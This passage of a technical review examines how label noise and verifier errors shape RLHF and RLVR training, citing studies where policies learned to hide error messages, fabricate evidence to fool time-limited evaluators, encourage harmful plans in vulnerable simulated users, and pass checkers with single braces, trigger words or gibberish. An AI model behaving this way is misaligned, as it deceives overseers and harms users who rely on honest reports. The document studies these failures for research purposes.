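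These experiments are therefore good evidence against the claim that bad labels always ruin learning, but they don't refute item 20. The label errors in them could depend on which digit an image showed, but not on anything else in the image, such as a smudge that made people misread it. Item 20 concerns such cases, where most people make the same mistake. The experiments also don't show how often these cases occur in human ratings.

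A policy is also more sensitive to rare errors than a classifier. If most raters are right about 99% of a fixed set of test images, a classifier trained on their labels can be 99% accurate. A policy can change which outputs it produces, and may learn to write mainly the kind that raters get wrong. When results are uncertain, a policy may learn the wrong method even if the majority of raters is right in every comparison. Suppose a safe method always produces work worth 5 points, while a risky one produces work worth 6 or 0 with equal probability. If enthusiastic raters score the 6 as 11, they still rank every result correctly. But the risky method now scores 5.5 on average, more than the safe one, although its true average is 3.

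Item 20's lethal conclusion requires two further assumptions. The system must be powerful enough to control or deceive people on a large scale, and training must find the behaviour with the highest rating, though it may settle on ordinary good behaviour instead. Experiments with image labels test neither assumption. There is direct support for the more limited claim that policies can learn to exploit errors in human ratings.

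### Feedback from people who see only part of the work

Raters can all make the same mistake because they lack the same information. Lang and colleagues analyse this case mathematically. In their setup, the policy has access to the full situation, but raters see only part of it, such as a log file. They form beliefs about what happened and compare outputs by the reward they expect under those beliefs. Standard RLHF treats the comparisons as if the raters had seen everything, so the learned reward reflects how good each output looks to them instead of how good it is.

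In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Suppose a visible failure is 5 points worse than stopping after the drivers, and a hidden failure is 10 points worse because nobody knows to fix it. If the agent suppresses the error message, the rater sees the same log as if it had stopped after the drivers. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that this log hides a failure, it seems only 2 points worse to her than stopping. The policy learns to hide errors because that 2-point penalty is smaller than the 5-point penalty for a visible failure.

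If the rater thinks a hidden failure is more than 50% likely, the policy no longer benefits from hiding failures, but this suspicion may create another problem. The rater also suspects an agent that sensibly stops after installing the drivers. The trained policy therefore attempts the CUDA installation even when it is unlikely to succeed, because a visible failure looks better to the rater than a suspiciously short log.

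Lang and colleagues call the first pattern *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*, which means giving up true reward to make a better impression. They prove that if RLHF with unlimited comparisons produces a policy that is not truly optimal, the policy must show at least one of these patterns relative to the best policy. The gap between apparent and true reward equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. A policy that looks at least as good as the best one but is actually worse must have a larger gap, so raters must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

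Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve this problem, but modelling the raters' beliefs can sometimes recover the true reward. In the CUDA example, however, successful installations look the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Comparisons therefore determine only the average value of these two cases, weighted by the raters' beliefs, and cannot show which one people would prefer.

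### Evaluators with little time

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF can teach models to mislead real people. They trained two seven-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. The question-answering model's reward came from models that predicted human judgements. The programming model's reward depended on passing only the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests.

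The evaluators had three minutes to choose between two possible answers after reading the model's argument, or ten minutes to judge a program. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. RLHF barely changed the share of outputs that were correct, but it raised the share that evaluators approved by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on programs.

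With one reward model, training the policy also raised the evaluators' error rate on the questions from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing. On questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. For programs, the same acceptance rate rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained models invented evidence or quoted it selectively, and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

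This is clear evidence of exploitation, because human approval rose while correctness did not. The evaluators' ratings played no part in training, so it is also evidence that a policy trained on an imitation of people's judgements can learn to mislead them. The program result is less surprising, because the researchers designed the reward to share the evaluators' known weakness. Both models are small and old by current standards, and the results do not show how often newer models mislead people or how well evaluators would do with more time.

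### Policies that single out some users

A policy can also exploit errors that only a few raters make, if it can identify those raters. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

When all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to produce them within a few rounds of training. It encouraged drug use in therapy-like conversations. When a booking failed, it claimed success or sometimes tried to talk the user out of the trip. Users often rewarded the false claim because they could not see the booking tool's error message.

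In another set of runs, only some of the therapy users were easy to manipulate. Their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users seemed independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while treating the others appropriately.

Ratings overwhelmingly favoured the correct behaviour across all users combined, but not among the vulnerable ones. A model that encouraged everyone would have received mostly negative ratings. Because the prompt contained clues about the user, the model could learn a different behaviour for each group, as in the earlier example of a policy that knows its rater's name. An overall noise rate of 2% would not reveal this, and a random sample of conversations might easily miss the harmful ones. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language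 often failed to detect the problem.

The vulnerable users in the simulation were probably easier to identify than real ones would be. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made these users reward harmful advice, and another language model wrote descriptions that hinted at their vulnerability. The experiment shows that training can teach a policy to target such users when these clues and incentives exist, but it does not measure how many real users give such feedback.

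OpenAI later had a related problem with real users. In April 2025, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery. Tests with a small group of users had looked positive before the release, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had made several changes at once, so user ratings may not have been the only cause, and it did not report that the model had singled out vulnerable people.

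## How a reward model turns label noise into fixed errors

In RLHF, raters usually compare outputs before the policy starts training, and a reward model trained on those comparisons supplies every score after that. The raters' errors may be random, but the reward model learns from one set of comparisons, so the effects of those errors stay in its scores for as long as the policy trains on them.

### From comparisons to frozen scores

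A reward model learns from pairs of outputs that raters have compared. In the standard method, which Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, take as their starting point, each comparison adds

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

to the loss that training minimises. Here r is the network's score, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns a gap in scores into the Bradley–Terry probability of a preference. The developer then freezes the network's parameters and trains the policy to raise its scores.

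When raters disagree about similar pairs, the reward model's loss is lowest if the gap in scores equals the log of the ratio of their votes. If four out of five raters prefer essays without an opening quotation, the best-fitting gap is log(4/1), or about 1.39 points. If three out of five prefer essays with a quotation, those essays get a bonus of log(3/2), or about 0.41 points.

Suppose an essay can have any of 40 habits, such as opening with a quotation, and each habit makes it either a point better or a point worse. Raters compare five pairs of essays for each habit. They always recognise the better essay, but faulty software reverses a random quarter of their labels. The majority is wrong if the software reverses at least three of the five labels, which has a probability of

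10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.10.

The reward model will therefore typically misjudge about four of the 40 habits.

If the developer collected the labels again, a different four habits would probably come out wrong, and the average over many collections would favour the better essay for every habit. But the policy trains on the scores from a single collection. If e(y) is the frozen model's error on output y, the expected update is

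∇J + Σ π(y) e(y) ∇log π(y).

If the noise had zero mean and were redrawn each time an output was scored, the second term would be zero. Here e(y) is fixed for each output, so sampling more essays from the policy only gives a more precise estimate of the sum, including the erroneous second term.

Collecting more labels before freezing the model helps much more. With 25 comparisons per habit, the majority label would be wrong for only about 0.3% of habits.

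A policy can still improve despite fixed errors of this kind. Suppose half of the habits are good, and the policy starts with each habit half the time, so its average true score is zero. Perfect labels would raise its score to 20 points. A reward model that misjudges two good habits and two bad ones would still raise it to 16, even though the policy picks up the two bad habits because of their undeserved bonuses. Even a three-to-two vote is right three times out of four in this example, so quality keeps rising on average as the policy adopts habits with weaker and weaker support.

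### Overoptimisation with and without label noise

In practice, quality often does fall. *Overoptimisation* is the stage of training or selection at which the reward model's score still rises while true quality falls. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used language models as simulated raters to test whether label noise contributes to overoptimisation.

AlpacaFarm sampled outputs for 10,000 instructions from a LLaMA model with seven billion parameters. It created 13 simulated raters by giving different prompts to GPT-4, ChatGPT and the older OpenAI model Davinci003, to imitate a varied group of people. It then replaced half the labels with coin flips, which reversed about a quarter of them, to imitate people's inconsistency. It measured quality by how often the simulated raters, without the added noise, preferred an output to one from Davinci003.

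In the main ablation, which used best-of-n sampling, Dubois and colleagues trained reward models on labels from the group of 13 or from a single GPT-4 prompt, with and without label flips. As n grew, win rates kept rising without flips but rose and then fell with them. The fall was steepest with both flips and varied raters, but flips alone seemed to be enough to cause it. Of the flip rates tested (0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%), 25% was the lowest to cause a fall, and higher rates generally made it worse.

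Variety among raters mattered less than flipped labels, perhaps because it added less disagreement. A new label differed from the majority of three others 10% of the time for the single GPT-4 prompt, 26% for the group of simulated raters, 43% for the group with flips, and 35% for human crowdworkers. Models optimised on the crowdworkers' labels also improved and then got worse. Best-of-n sampling performed best at around n = 16, and PPO performed best after 40 to 80 of its 390 training steps.

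When people judged the outputs, the policy trained on noisy simulated labels beat Davinci003 43% of the time, compared with 44% for the model before reinforcement learning. The policy trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt won 50% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as the simulated group did before the flips, so the consistency of its labels probably explains much of the gain.

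But the policy trained on human labels did best, at 55%, even though those labels were much less consistent than GPT-4's. The human raters probably shared more of the final judges' tastes. Noisy labels can therefore be better than consistent ones if, on average, they are closer to what the judges prefer.

The simulation leaves out errors that raters and judges share. Both humans and simulated raters preferred the longer output more than 60% of the time, and best-of-16 sampling increased the average output length from 278 to 570 characters. If some of that extra text was padding, it still raised the win rates. The ablation is good evidence that random label noise can cause overoptimisation, but steadily rising win rates do not show that a policy has stopped exploiting its raters' shared preferences.

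### Stable accuracy and falling confidence

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reaches the more reassuring conclusion that reward model performance remains unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels are wrong. Shen and colleagues trained reward models with 350 million to seven billion parameters on four preference datasets and reversed a growing share of the labels. With 30% reversed, 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 90% of their best accuracy on test pairs, and the lowest kept 78.9%.

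That conclusion understates the loss, because guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. If a model starts at 70% accuracy and keeps 93% of it, the model is right 65% of the time and has lost a quarter of its advantage over guessing. If it keeps 78.9%, it has lost about three quarters of that advantage.

The reward models also became less confident as the flip rate rose, with their predicted probabilities moving towards 50%. This matches the Bradley–Terry model, in which random flips shrink the gaps between scores but don't change the ranking.

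Lower confidence can improve a model's calibration even when the model makes more mistakes. The *calibration error* measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. On the dataset UltraFeedback, it fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when 30% of the labels were wrong. For example, a model that is 90% confident and right 72% of the time has a calibration error of 0.18, while one that is 77% confident and right 68% of the time has an error of 0.09.

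With a fixed KL penalty, smaller gaps between scores also keep the policy closer to its starting point, which may limit both exploitation and learning. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, enlarges the gaps again and largely removes this effect. Dubois and colleagues noted that the right penalty depends on the scale of the scores, and they used a penalty ten times as large for human labels as for simulated ones.

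### Accurate on old outputs, wrong on new ones

The two studies are compatible because they test different outputs. Accuracy tests usually use pairs from the same source as the training data, but a policy moves towards outputs with unusually high scores, which may look very different from that data.

Suppose that in each of 400 training pairs, the two essays are equally good and differ only by one quotation. Raters choose between them at random, and by chance their votes will typically imply a bonus or penalty of about 0.1 points per quotation. If no training essay has more than two quotations, a bonus of this size changes any gap in scores by at most 0.2 points. It will rarely reverse the ranking of two essays that clearly differ in quality, so test accuracy hardly changes. But the policy can write an essay with 50 quotations, which gets five undeserved points if the reward model keeps adding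 0.1 points for each one.

Reversing a quarter of all labels leaves this accidental bonus about the same size but cuts the measured gaps between good and bad essays by half or more, so the bonus becomes at least twice as large relative to real quality. Accidental patterns shrink with the square root of the number of labels, so the developer would need at least four times as many labels to compensate. By this estimate, AlpacaFarm's 10,000 labels with a quarter reversed were no more useful than 2,500 clean ones. Training a reward model on 2,500 clean labels would test this explanation.

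Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, observed the same kind of extrapolation in simulated robots. A program used the true reward to compare recorded movements, and a network learned from up to 52,326 of these comparisons. They then trained a policy on the network's scores. Even with perfect labels, networks with high test accuracy produced poor policies.

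| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Policy's success with learned reward | Policy's success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, faster movements had slightly higher true reward in the training data. The network gave a small bonus for speed, and the policy learned to fold the robot's arm and spin it much faster than in any recorded movement. In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in most recordings. The network rewarded movement in that direction even after the spoon had passed the mouth, so the policy moved the spoon behind the person's head.

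Label noise made these failures worse. One simulated rater followed the Bradley–Terry model and mislabelled only about 3% of the pairs. The reward model trained on these labels was at least as accurate on test pairs as the one trained on perfect labels, but it produced a policy that performed far worse.

Tien and colleagues then measured how far each learned reward was from the true one in the feeding task. They used EPIC, a distance measure that compares reward functions without training policies on them.

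| Labels | Distance on the reward model's training data | Distance on behaviour seen during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy | 0.136 | 0.164 |

On familiar behaviour, the reward model trained on noisy labels matched the true reward better than the one trained on perfect labels, but it did worse on the unfamiliar movements the policy produced. It may have done better on the training data because labels with Bradley–Terry noise, unlike perfect labels, contain information about the size of a preference. The differences are small and averaged over only three training runs, so they illustrate how the two findings can both be true but do not show how large the effect usually is.

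Label noise also led the policy further from the reward model's training data in three of four comparisons, the exception being the reaching task with the largest dataset. Collecting more labels did not solve the problem, and when the share of wrong labels stayed the same, it appeared to make policies worse. More labels should reduce accidental patterns, but they cannot remove a pattern present in all the recorded movements, such as the link between speed and success.

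Tien and colleagues also tried to keep the policy's behaviour close to the reward model's training data by training a second network to distinguish the two and using its output as a penalty. Performance got even worse, apparently because the policy exploited the second network too. They did not update that network while the policy trained, so its errors were also fixed.

Reward models for language models show a similar loss of accuracy. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, used a large reward model as the source of true scores and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then trained a seven-billion-parameter policy and sorted its responses by whether they contained a token that the reward model's training data did not support in that context. The small reward model ranked supported responses correctly 75.9%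 of the time, about as accurately as it ranked its test pairs. Its accuracy fell to 58.1% on unsupported responses, which became more common as the policy trained.

The small models learned from another model's judgements, so this result does not depend on inconsistent raters. Label noise therefore adds to an existing problem. Dai and colleagues also cite a 2023 finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that larger reward models and datasets can reduce overoptimisation. This finding is consistent with the estimate that reversed labels act partly like a smaller dataset, although Tien and colleagues' robot experiments show that more data does not always help.

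### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Test accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally, although some hardly affect a policy. Shang and colleagues classify an error in a fixed reward as harmful if it slows the rise in true reward during policy-gradient training, benign if it has little effect on that rise, and beneficial if it speeds it up.

In one of their simulations, the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all others have −1. Suppose the outputs are essays, and a policy starts by writing the best one 1% of the time, the mediocre one 30% of the time and poor ones otherwise. Its average reward is −0.44. In the simplest version of their theory, where outputs share no features, an output's logit rises at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. The initial rate is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the best essay and 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.372 for the mediocre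 one. The mediocre essay's logit therefore rises 26 times as fast at first, and the policy may get stuck on it for a long time.

A *beneficial* error would give the mediocre essay a score of −1. The policy's average score would then be −0.98, and only the best essay would have a positive advantage. That essay's logit would rise at a rate of 0.020 while the others fell slightly, so the policy would move directly towards it.

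Giving a score of −0.5 instead of −1 to a poor essay that the policy rarely writes would be a *benign* error. The essay would still score below the policy's average, so training would generally make it less likely.

A *harmful* error could give a score of 0.8 to a padded essay that deserves −1 and that the policy already writes 20% of the time. The best essay would still have the highest score, but the policy could get stuck on the padded one, just as it could on the mediocre one. If the padded essay scored higher than the best one, further training could make the policy settle on it permanently.

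Random label flips can create all three kinds of error. The kind a flip creates depends partly on the policy, so the same reward model may work well for one policy and badly for another. A developer who doesn't know the true rewards cannot keep only the beneficial errors, and there is no reason to expect random flips to favour them.

Shang and colleagues use the classification to adjust the accuracy measure, ignoring a wrong ranking if every inferior output in the comparison scores below the policy's average. They tested the adjusted measure by training four language models with each of 13 reward models, using a separate reward model as the source of true scores. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. High accuracy, even when adjusted this way, is therefore weak evidence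 that a reward model will train a good policy.

Another experiment tested whether mediocre outputs can hold back a real language model. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to meet two constraints in each response. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one. The model could learn both when only responses that met both constraints earned a reward. In some cases, however, the model learned both constraints with partial credit and failed without it.

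These experiments support the general idea, but the proofs cover only a single prompt. Real outputs also share features, so if a mediocre essay resembles the best one closely enough, learning to write the mediocre essay need not delay the policy and may bring it closer to the best one.

### Retraining on the policy's new outputs

A developer can collect new labels during training by sampling outputs from the current policy, asking raters to compare them and refitting the reward model. The errors in the new labels are independent of those in the old ones. In the example with 40 habits, suppose three of the five labels for opening quotations were wrong. If raters compare another 20 pairs at the example's error rate, most of the 25 labels will be wrong only if at least ten of the new ones are, which has a probability of about 1.4%.

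Labelling new outputs can also correct the reward model's mistaken extrapolation. If the original essays had at most two quotations and the policy now writes essays with ten, raters can judge the new essays directly. Relabelling only the old essays would reduce their label noise but give no evidence about essays with ten quotations.

Retraining does not correct a preference that all the raters share, because the new labels will reflect it too. It also leaves errors on outputs the policy has not yet produced. Once the new scores no longer favour quotations, the policy may move towards another feature that the reward model scores too highly, which the developer can correct only with another round of labels.

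Tien and colleagues tried 50 rounds of retraining on their robots. In each round, they sampled ten movements from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the original recordings, and updated both the reward model and the policy. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly.

A shortage of new data probably doesn't explain this failure, because the 50 rounds produced 500 new movements and the largest original dataset had 324. The ten movements in each round came from the same policy and may have been too similar to reveal the reward's errors, or the updates in each round may have been too short. Tien and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and still consider repeated data collection promising. The labels came from the true reward, so the experiment tested whether retraining corrects mistaken extrapolation, not how well it removes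 random label noise.

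## When a verifier's mistakes slow learning and when they redirect it

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier replaces the learned reward model. Most verifiers return only 1 or 0, so they can err only by accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a correct one. The rates of these mistakes largely determine how training turns out if the mistakes are random, but rates measured before training may be poor predictors of the result if the policy can learn to cause the mistakes.

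### False positives, false negatives and Youden's index

A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a *false negative* is a correct answer that it rejects. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. *Youden's index*, J, combines the two:

J = 1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate.

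A verifier's J is the rate at which it accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that flips a coin has a J of 0, even if the coin is unfair. A verifier with a negative J accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors. The table gives three of the measurements they collected, with J calculated from the error rates.

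| Verifier | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on other test sets | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

J measures how much of the true difference in reward remains after the verifier's errors. If a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, a correct answer gets an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, so J is 0.8 instead of the 1 a perfect verifier would give. Subtracting the group's mean reward leaves only this difference.

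### Learning with uniform error rates

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J implies for GRPO. They assumed that the verifier's chance of accepting an answer depends only on whether the answer is correct. In the simplest version of their model, the policy chooses between one correct and one wrong answer to a prompt.

Let p be the probability of the wrong answer and z its logit, so p = 1/(1 + e^−z). The score function is 1 − p when the policy samples the wrong answer and −p when it samples the correct one. The average update to z is therefore proportional to

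p(1 − p) × (average advantage of wrong answer − average advantage of correct answer).

In a large group, the standard deviation by which GRPO divides is σ = √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of answers that the verifier accepts. The difference in the bracket is then −J/σ. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so with learning rate η,

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

Every factor except J is positive as long as the policy sometimes writes each answer. If J is above zero, the wrong answer becomes less likely until it disappears. If J is zero, the average update is zero and the policy only drifts randomly. If J is below zero, the wrong answer takes over. Rad and colleagues show that the sign of J has the same effect when there are many correct and many wrong answers, as long as the error rates stay uniform.

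They summarise the case of positive J as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. The slowdown varies during training. With the 90%/10% verifier, the equation gives 80% of the noise-free speed when half the answers are wrong, but only about 25% when 1% are wrong. With a perfect verifier, a rare wrong answer gets a very large negative advantage because the standard deviation of its group's rewards is small. False negatives keep that standard deviation high, which shrinks the penalty.

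Late in training, the share of wrong answers falls in proportion to 1/t² if the verifier makes no false negatives, and to 1/t if it makes some, where t is training time. Cutting the remaining errors tenfold therefore takes about three times as much training without false negatives and ten times as much with them.

A KL penalty also changes the final result, because training settles where the penalty's pull towards the starting policy balances the push from the reward. A smaller J generally weakens that push, so the policy ends up closer to where it started. Gupta and Joshi report that independent flips lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points in experiments with a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data. Those experiments also left out clipping, and restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points.

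### The test on programming problems

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model. They trained it with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems, sampling eight programs for each. They treated the unit-test results as correct and flipped them at random, independently for each program. They ran each setting five times, with two passes through the problems per run and no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

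| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change fits the theory in every row. The claim that noise leaves the final result unchanged is less certain, because the runs stopped after 1,410 updates with their scores still far apart. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell what would have happened with longer training.

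The collapse at J = −0.1 was also much faster than the equation predicts. At the starting accuracy, the push towards wrong answers should have been less than a third as strong as the push towards correct ones in either run at J = 0.3. The paper suggests that the worsening model may have written more programs that exceeded the length limit. The training software gave these zero, which would have made J lower.

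The two runs at J = 0.3 show that J alone doesn't determine how fast the policy learns. Rad and colleagues take the better result with false negatives as support for their late-training formulas, but those formulas predict faster progress in the run without false negatives. They also describe a stage of training that a model solving 15% of its problems is far from reaching. The theory fits the result better when applied to early training. For a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, the average update from a group of eight is about 25% larger with the false negatives than with the false positives. With only false negatives, every accepted program is correct, whereas a 70% false-positive rate means that most accepted programs are wrong.

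### A rare wrong output that always passes

Now suppose the verifier still accepts 90% of correct outputs and 10% of ordinary wrong ones, but always accepts one rare kind of wrong output, such as a single bracket. At the start, half of the policy's outputs are correct and one in a million is of the rare kind, so J is 0.80, almost exactly what it would be without the rare kind.

An *exponential-weights* update multiplies each output's probability by e^(η × average observed reward), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Rad and colleagues derive a version of this rule for training that limits the KL divergence between successive policies. With η = 1, the output probabilities change as follows.

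| Round | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Rare wrong | Average observed reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.0001% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.0004% | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 17 | 99.999% | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.90 | −0.01 |
| 100 | 95.8% | 0% | 4.2% | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| 132 | 48% | 0% | 52% | 0.95 | −0.10 |
| 180 | 0.8% | 0% | 99.2% | 1.00 | −0.10 |

Each round multiplies the ratio of rare wrong outputs to correct ones by e^(1 − 0.9) = e^0.1, or about 1.11. The wrong outputs therefore overtake the correct ones after 10 × ln(500,000) rounds, or about 131. If they began at one in a billion, they would need only 69 more rounds, and they would eventually overtake the correct outputs from any starting probability above zero.

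J turns negative because the false-positive rate is an average over the wrong outputs that the policy currently writes. Training removes the ordinary wrong outputs first, and nearly all that remain are the kind that always passes, so the false-positive rate rises from 10% to 100% although the verifier hasn't changed. Accuracy peaks at about round 17, just as J reaches zero, so the sign of the current J still gives the direction of learning. Rad and colleagues note that the error rates can change during training and that their equation describes each moment separately. But they also advise developers to estimate J early, and in this example an early estimate would have been positive, with no warning of the later drop in accuracy.

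In the final phase, the policy exploits the verifier's mistakes, and average observed reward rises from 0.90 to 1.00 while true reward falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. For most of the first 100 rounds, a developer would see a stable reward and almost perfect accuracy.

The example uses exact averages, so every output influences every round. In a real run, an output can earn a reward only if the policy samples it. With 2,048 samples per batch, a one-in-a-million output would appear about once in 490 batches. The plain policy gradient also moves an output's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the delay grows at least in proportion to the output's rarity, not to the logarithm of its rarity. The danger is greater when the same trick works on every prompt, because the policy has many chances to find it and each success makes the trick more likely on all of them.

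### Planted errors in an arithmetic checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such errors to an exact checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Because they knew every correct answer, they could track true and observed reward throughout training.

Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly delayed learning. A checker that rejected correct answers containing a common marker for displayed formulas had the same effect. The policy first stopped using the marker and then learned arithmetic from accurate rewards. This kind of false negative doesn't reward wrong answers, and the policy can avoid it while still answering correctly.

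False positives did more damage. One checker accepted any answer within a certain relative error of the truth. By about step 50, almost every output passed, so hardly any group contained both rewards of 1 and rewards of 0, and learning stalled. The policy kept the rough arithmetic it had learned, but exact answers got no more reward than close ones.

Another checker accepted every output that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy solved 85.6% of problems at the first attempt with the exact checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". After writing "Certainly", the policy still worked through the sum, usually correctly. With "python", it learned to write code and invent its output instead of using the reasoning that had produced correct answers.

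The initial false-positive rate predicted these outcomes poorly, and training could collapse even when the rate was very low. Egashira and colleagues instead looked at how often the policy initially produced the trigger and at the advantage of outputs containing it. According to Gupta and Joshi, the product of this frequency and advantage tracks the loss of accuracy. The policy did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time, because the trigger's advantage was too low.

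The effect of a verifier's errors also depends on which wrong answers it accepts. Training plateaued with a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the correct answer, but collapsed with one that accepted them on only one side, even though the second checker accepted fewer wrong answers. This is likely because the safest target under two-sided tolerance is the correct answer, while under one-sided tolerance a policy that calculates imprecisely passes more often if it aims slightly to the accepted side.

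These experiments show that a policy's ability to trigger a verifier's error can matter more than how often that error occurs at first. They don't show how often real verifiers have such weaknesses, because the tasks are simple and the researchers chose the triggers.

### Exploits against model-based verifiers

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) compared rule-based mathematics verifiers with language-model verifiers. More than 99% of the answers that the rules accepted were correct, but on average the rules rejected 14% of correct answers. They could fail to match 180 minutes with 3 hours, for instance. These mistaken rejections became more common as the models writing the answers became stronger.

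The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using a language model to recheck only the answers that the rules had rejected. With an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter model as the second checker, the average score on six mathematics benchmarks reached 57.3, compared with 55.0 for the rules alone and 41.0 before training. More training did not close the gap. Systematic false negatives may therefore do more than delay learning when the policy can't easily avoid them, for example when the rules reject the correct answer in every form the policy normally uses.

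Next, the researchers fine-tuned the second checker to judge answers better. On a fixed test set, the share of accepted answers that were correct rose from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers that it accepted rose from 49% to 62%. But it was a worse training signal. After about 450 training iterations, the observed reward rose sharply while fewer answers were correct according to GPT-4o, which supplied the true scores. Benchmark accuracy then collapsed. The policy had learned to submit a single character, such as an opening brace, or long gibberish.

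This closely resembles the rare accepted output. As with learned reward models, the verifier was accurate on ordinary answers but not on the ones the policy learned to write. Few real attempts at a mathematics problem consist of a single brace, so errors on such answers would hardly have affected the verifier's test score.

An exploit doesn't have to succeed every time to increase a policy's reward. The fine-tuned checker accepted 29.5% of the fake answers made of empty symbols that Huang and colleagues submitted. A correct answer would do better, but a policy that solves a problem only one time in ten would get more reward on average by submitting a symbol that passes three times in ten than by trying to solve it.

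The original checker accepted 23.6% of the empty symbols and 20.8% of the gibberish, yet the policy did not exploit it during training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the flaw. Chance may also have contributed. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Li's team in which five of ten runs against the same kind of judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is safe.

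Verifiers that give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning were much harder to fool. Huang and colleagues suggest that when a verifier does write out its reasoning, a fake answer can steer it. xVerify-3B-Ia, which gives only a verdict, accepted at most about 1% of fake answers in each main category. When the team used it in training, the observed reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment, and accuracy kept rising. This result comes from one training run, and GPT-4o is itself a model-based judge, although its verdicts closely matched those of human annotators on 1,000 ordinary answers.

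Other model-based judges have failed in similar ways. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 94% of a policy's outputs eventually became the phrase "Thought Process:" because the judge tended to accept openings that sounded like reasoning. A verifier's error rate also changes with the model it judges. One verifier that had no reference answers accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong answers but 83% of a strong model's.

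Checkers that apply fixed rules can have loopholes too. On a logic benchmark in the same survey, models had to infer a general rule from examples, but the checker tested only the labels the rule produced. Trained models learned to list the labels one by one instead. True and observed reward began to diverge at about step 250. Some weak checkers do little harm, however. In one case, incomplete unit tests inflated the training reward by more than 8 points but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.2 points.

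### Random flips of the reward

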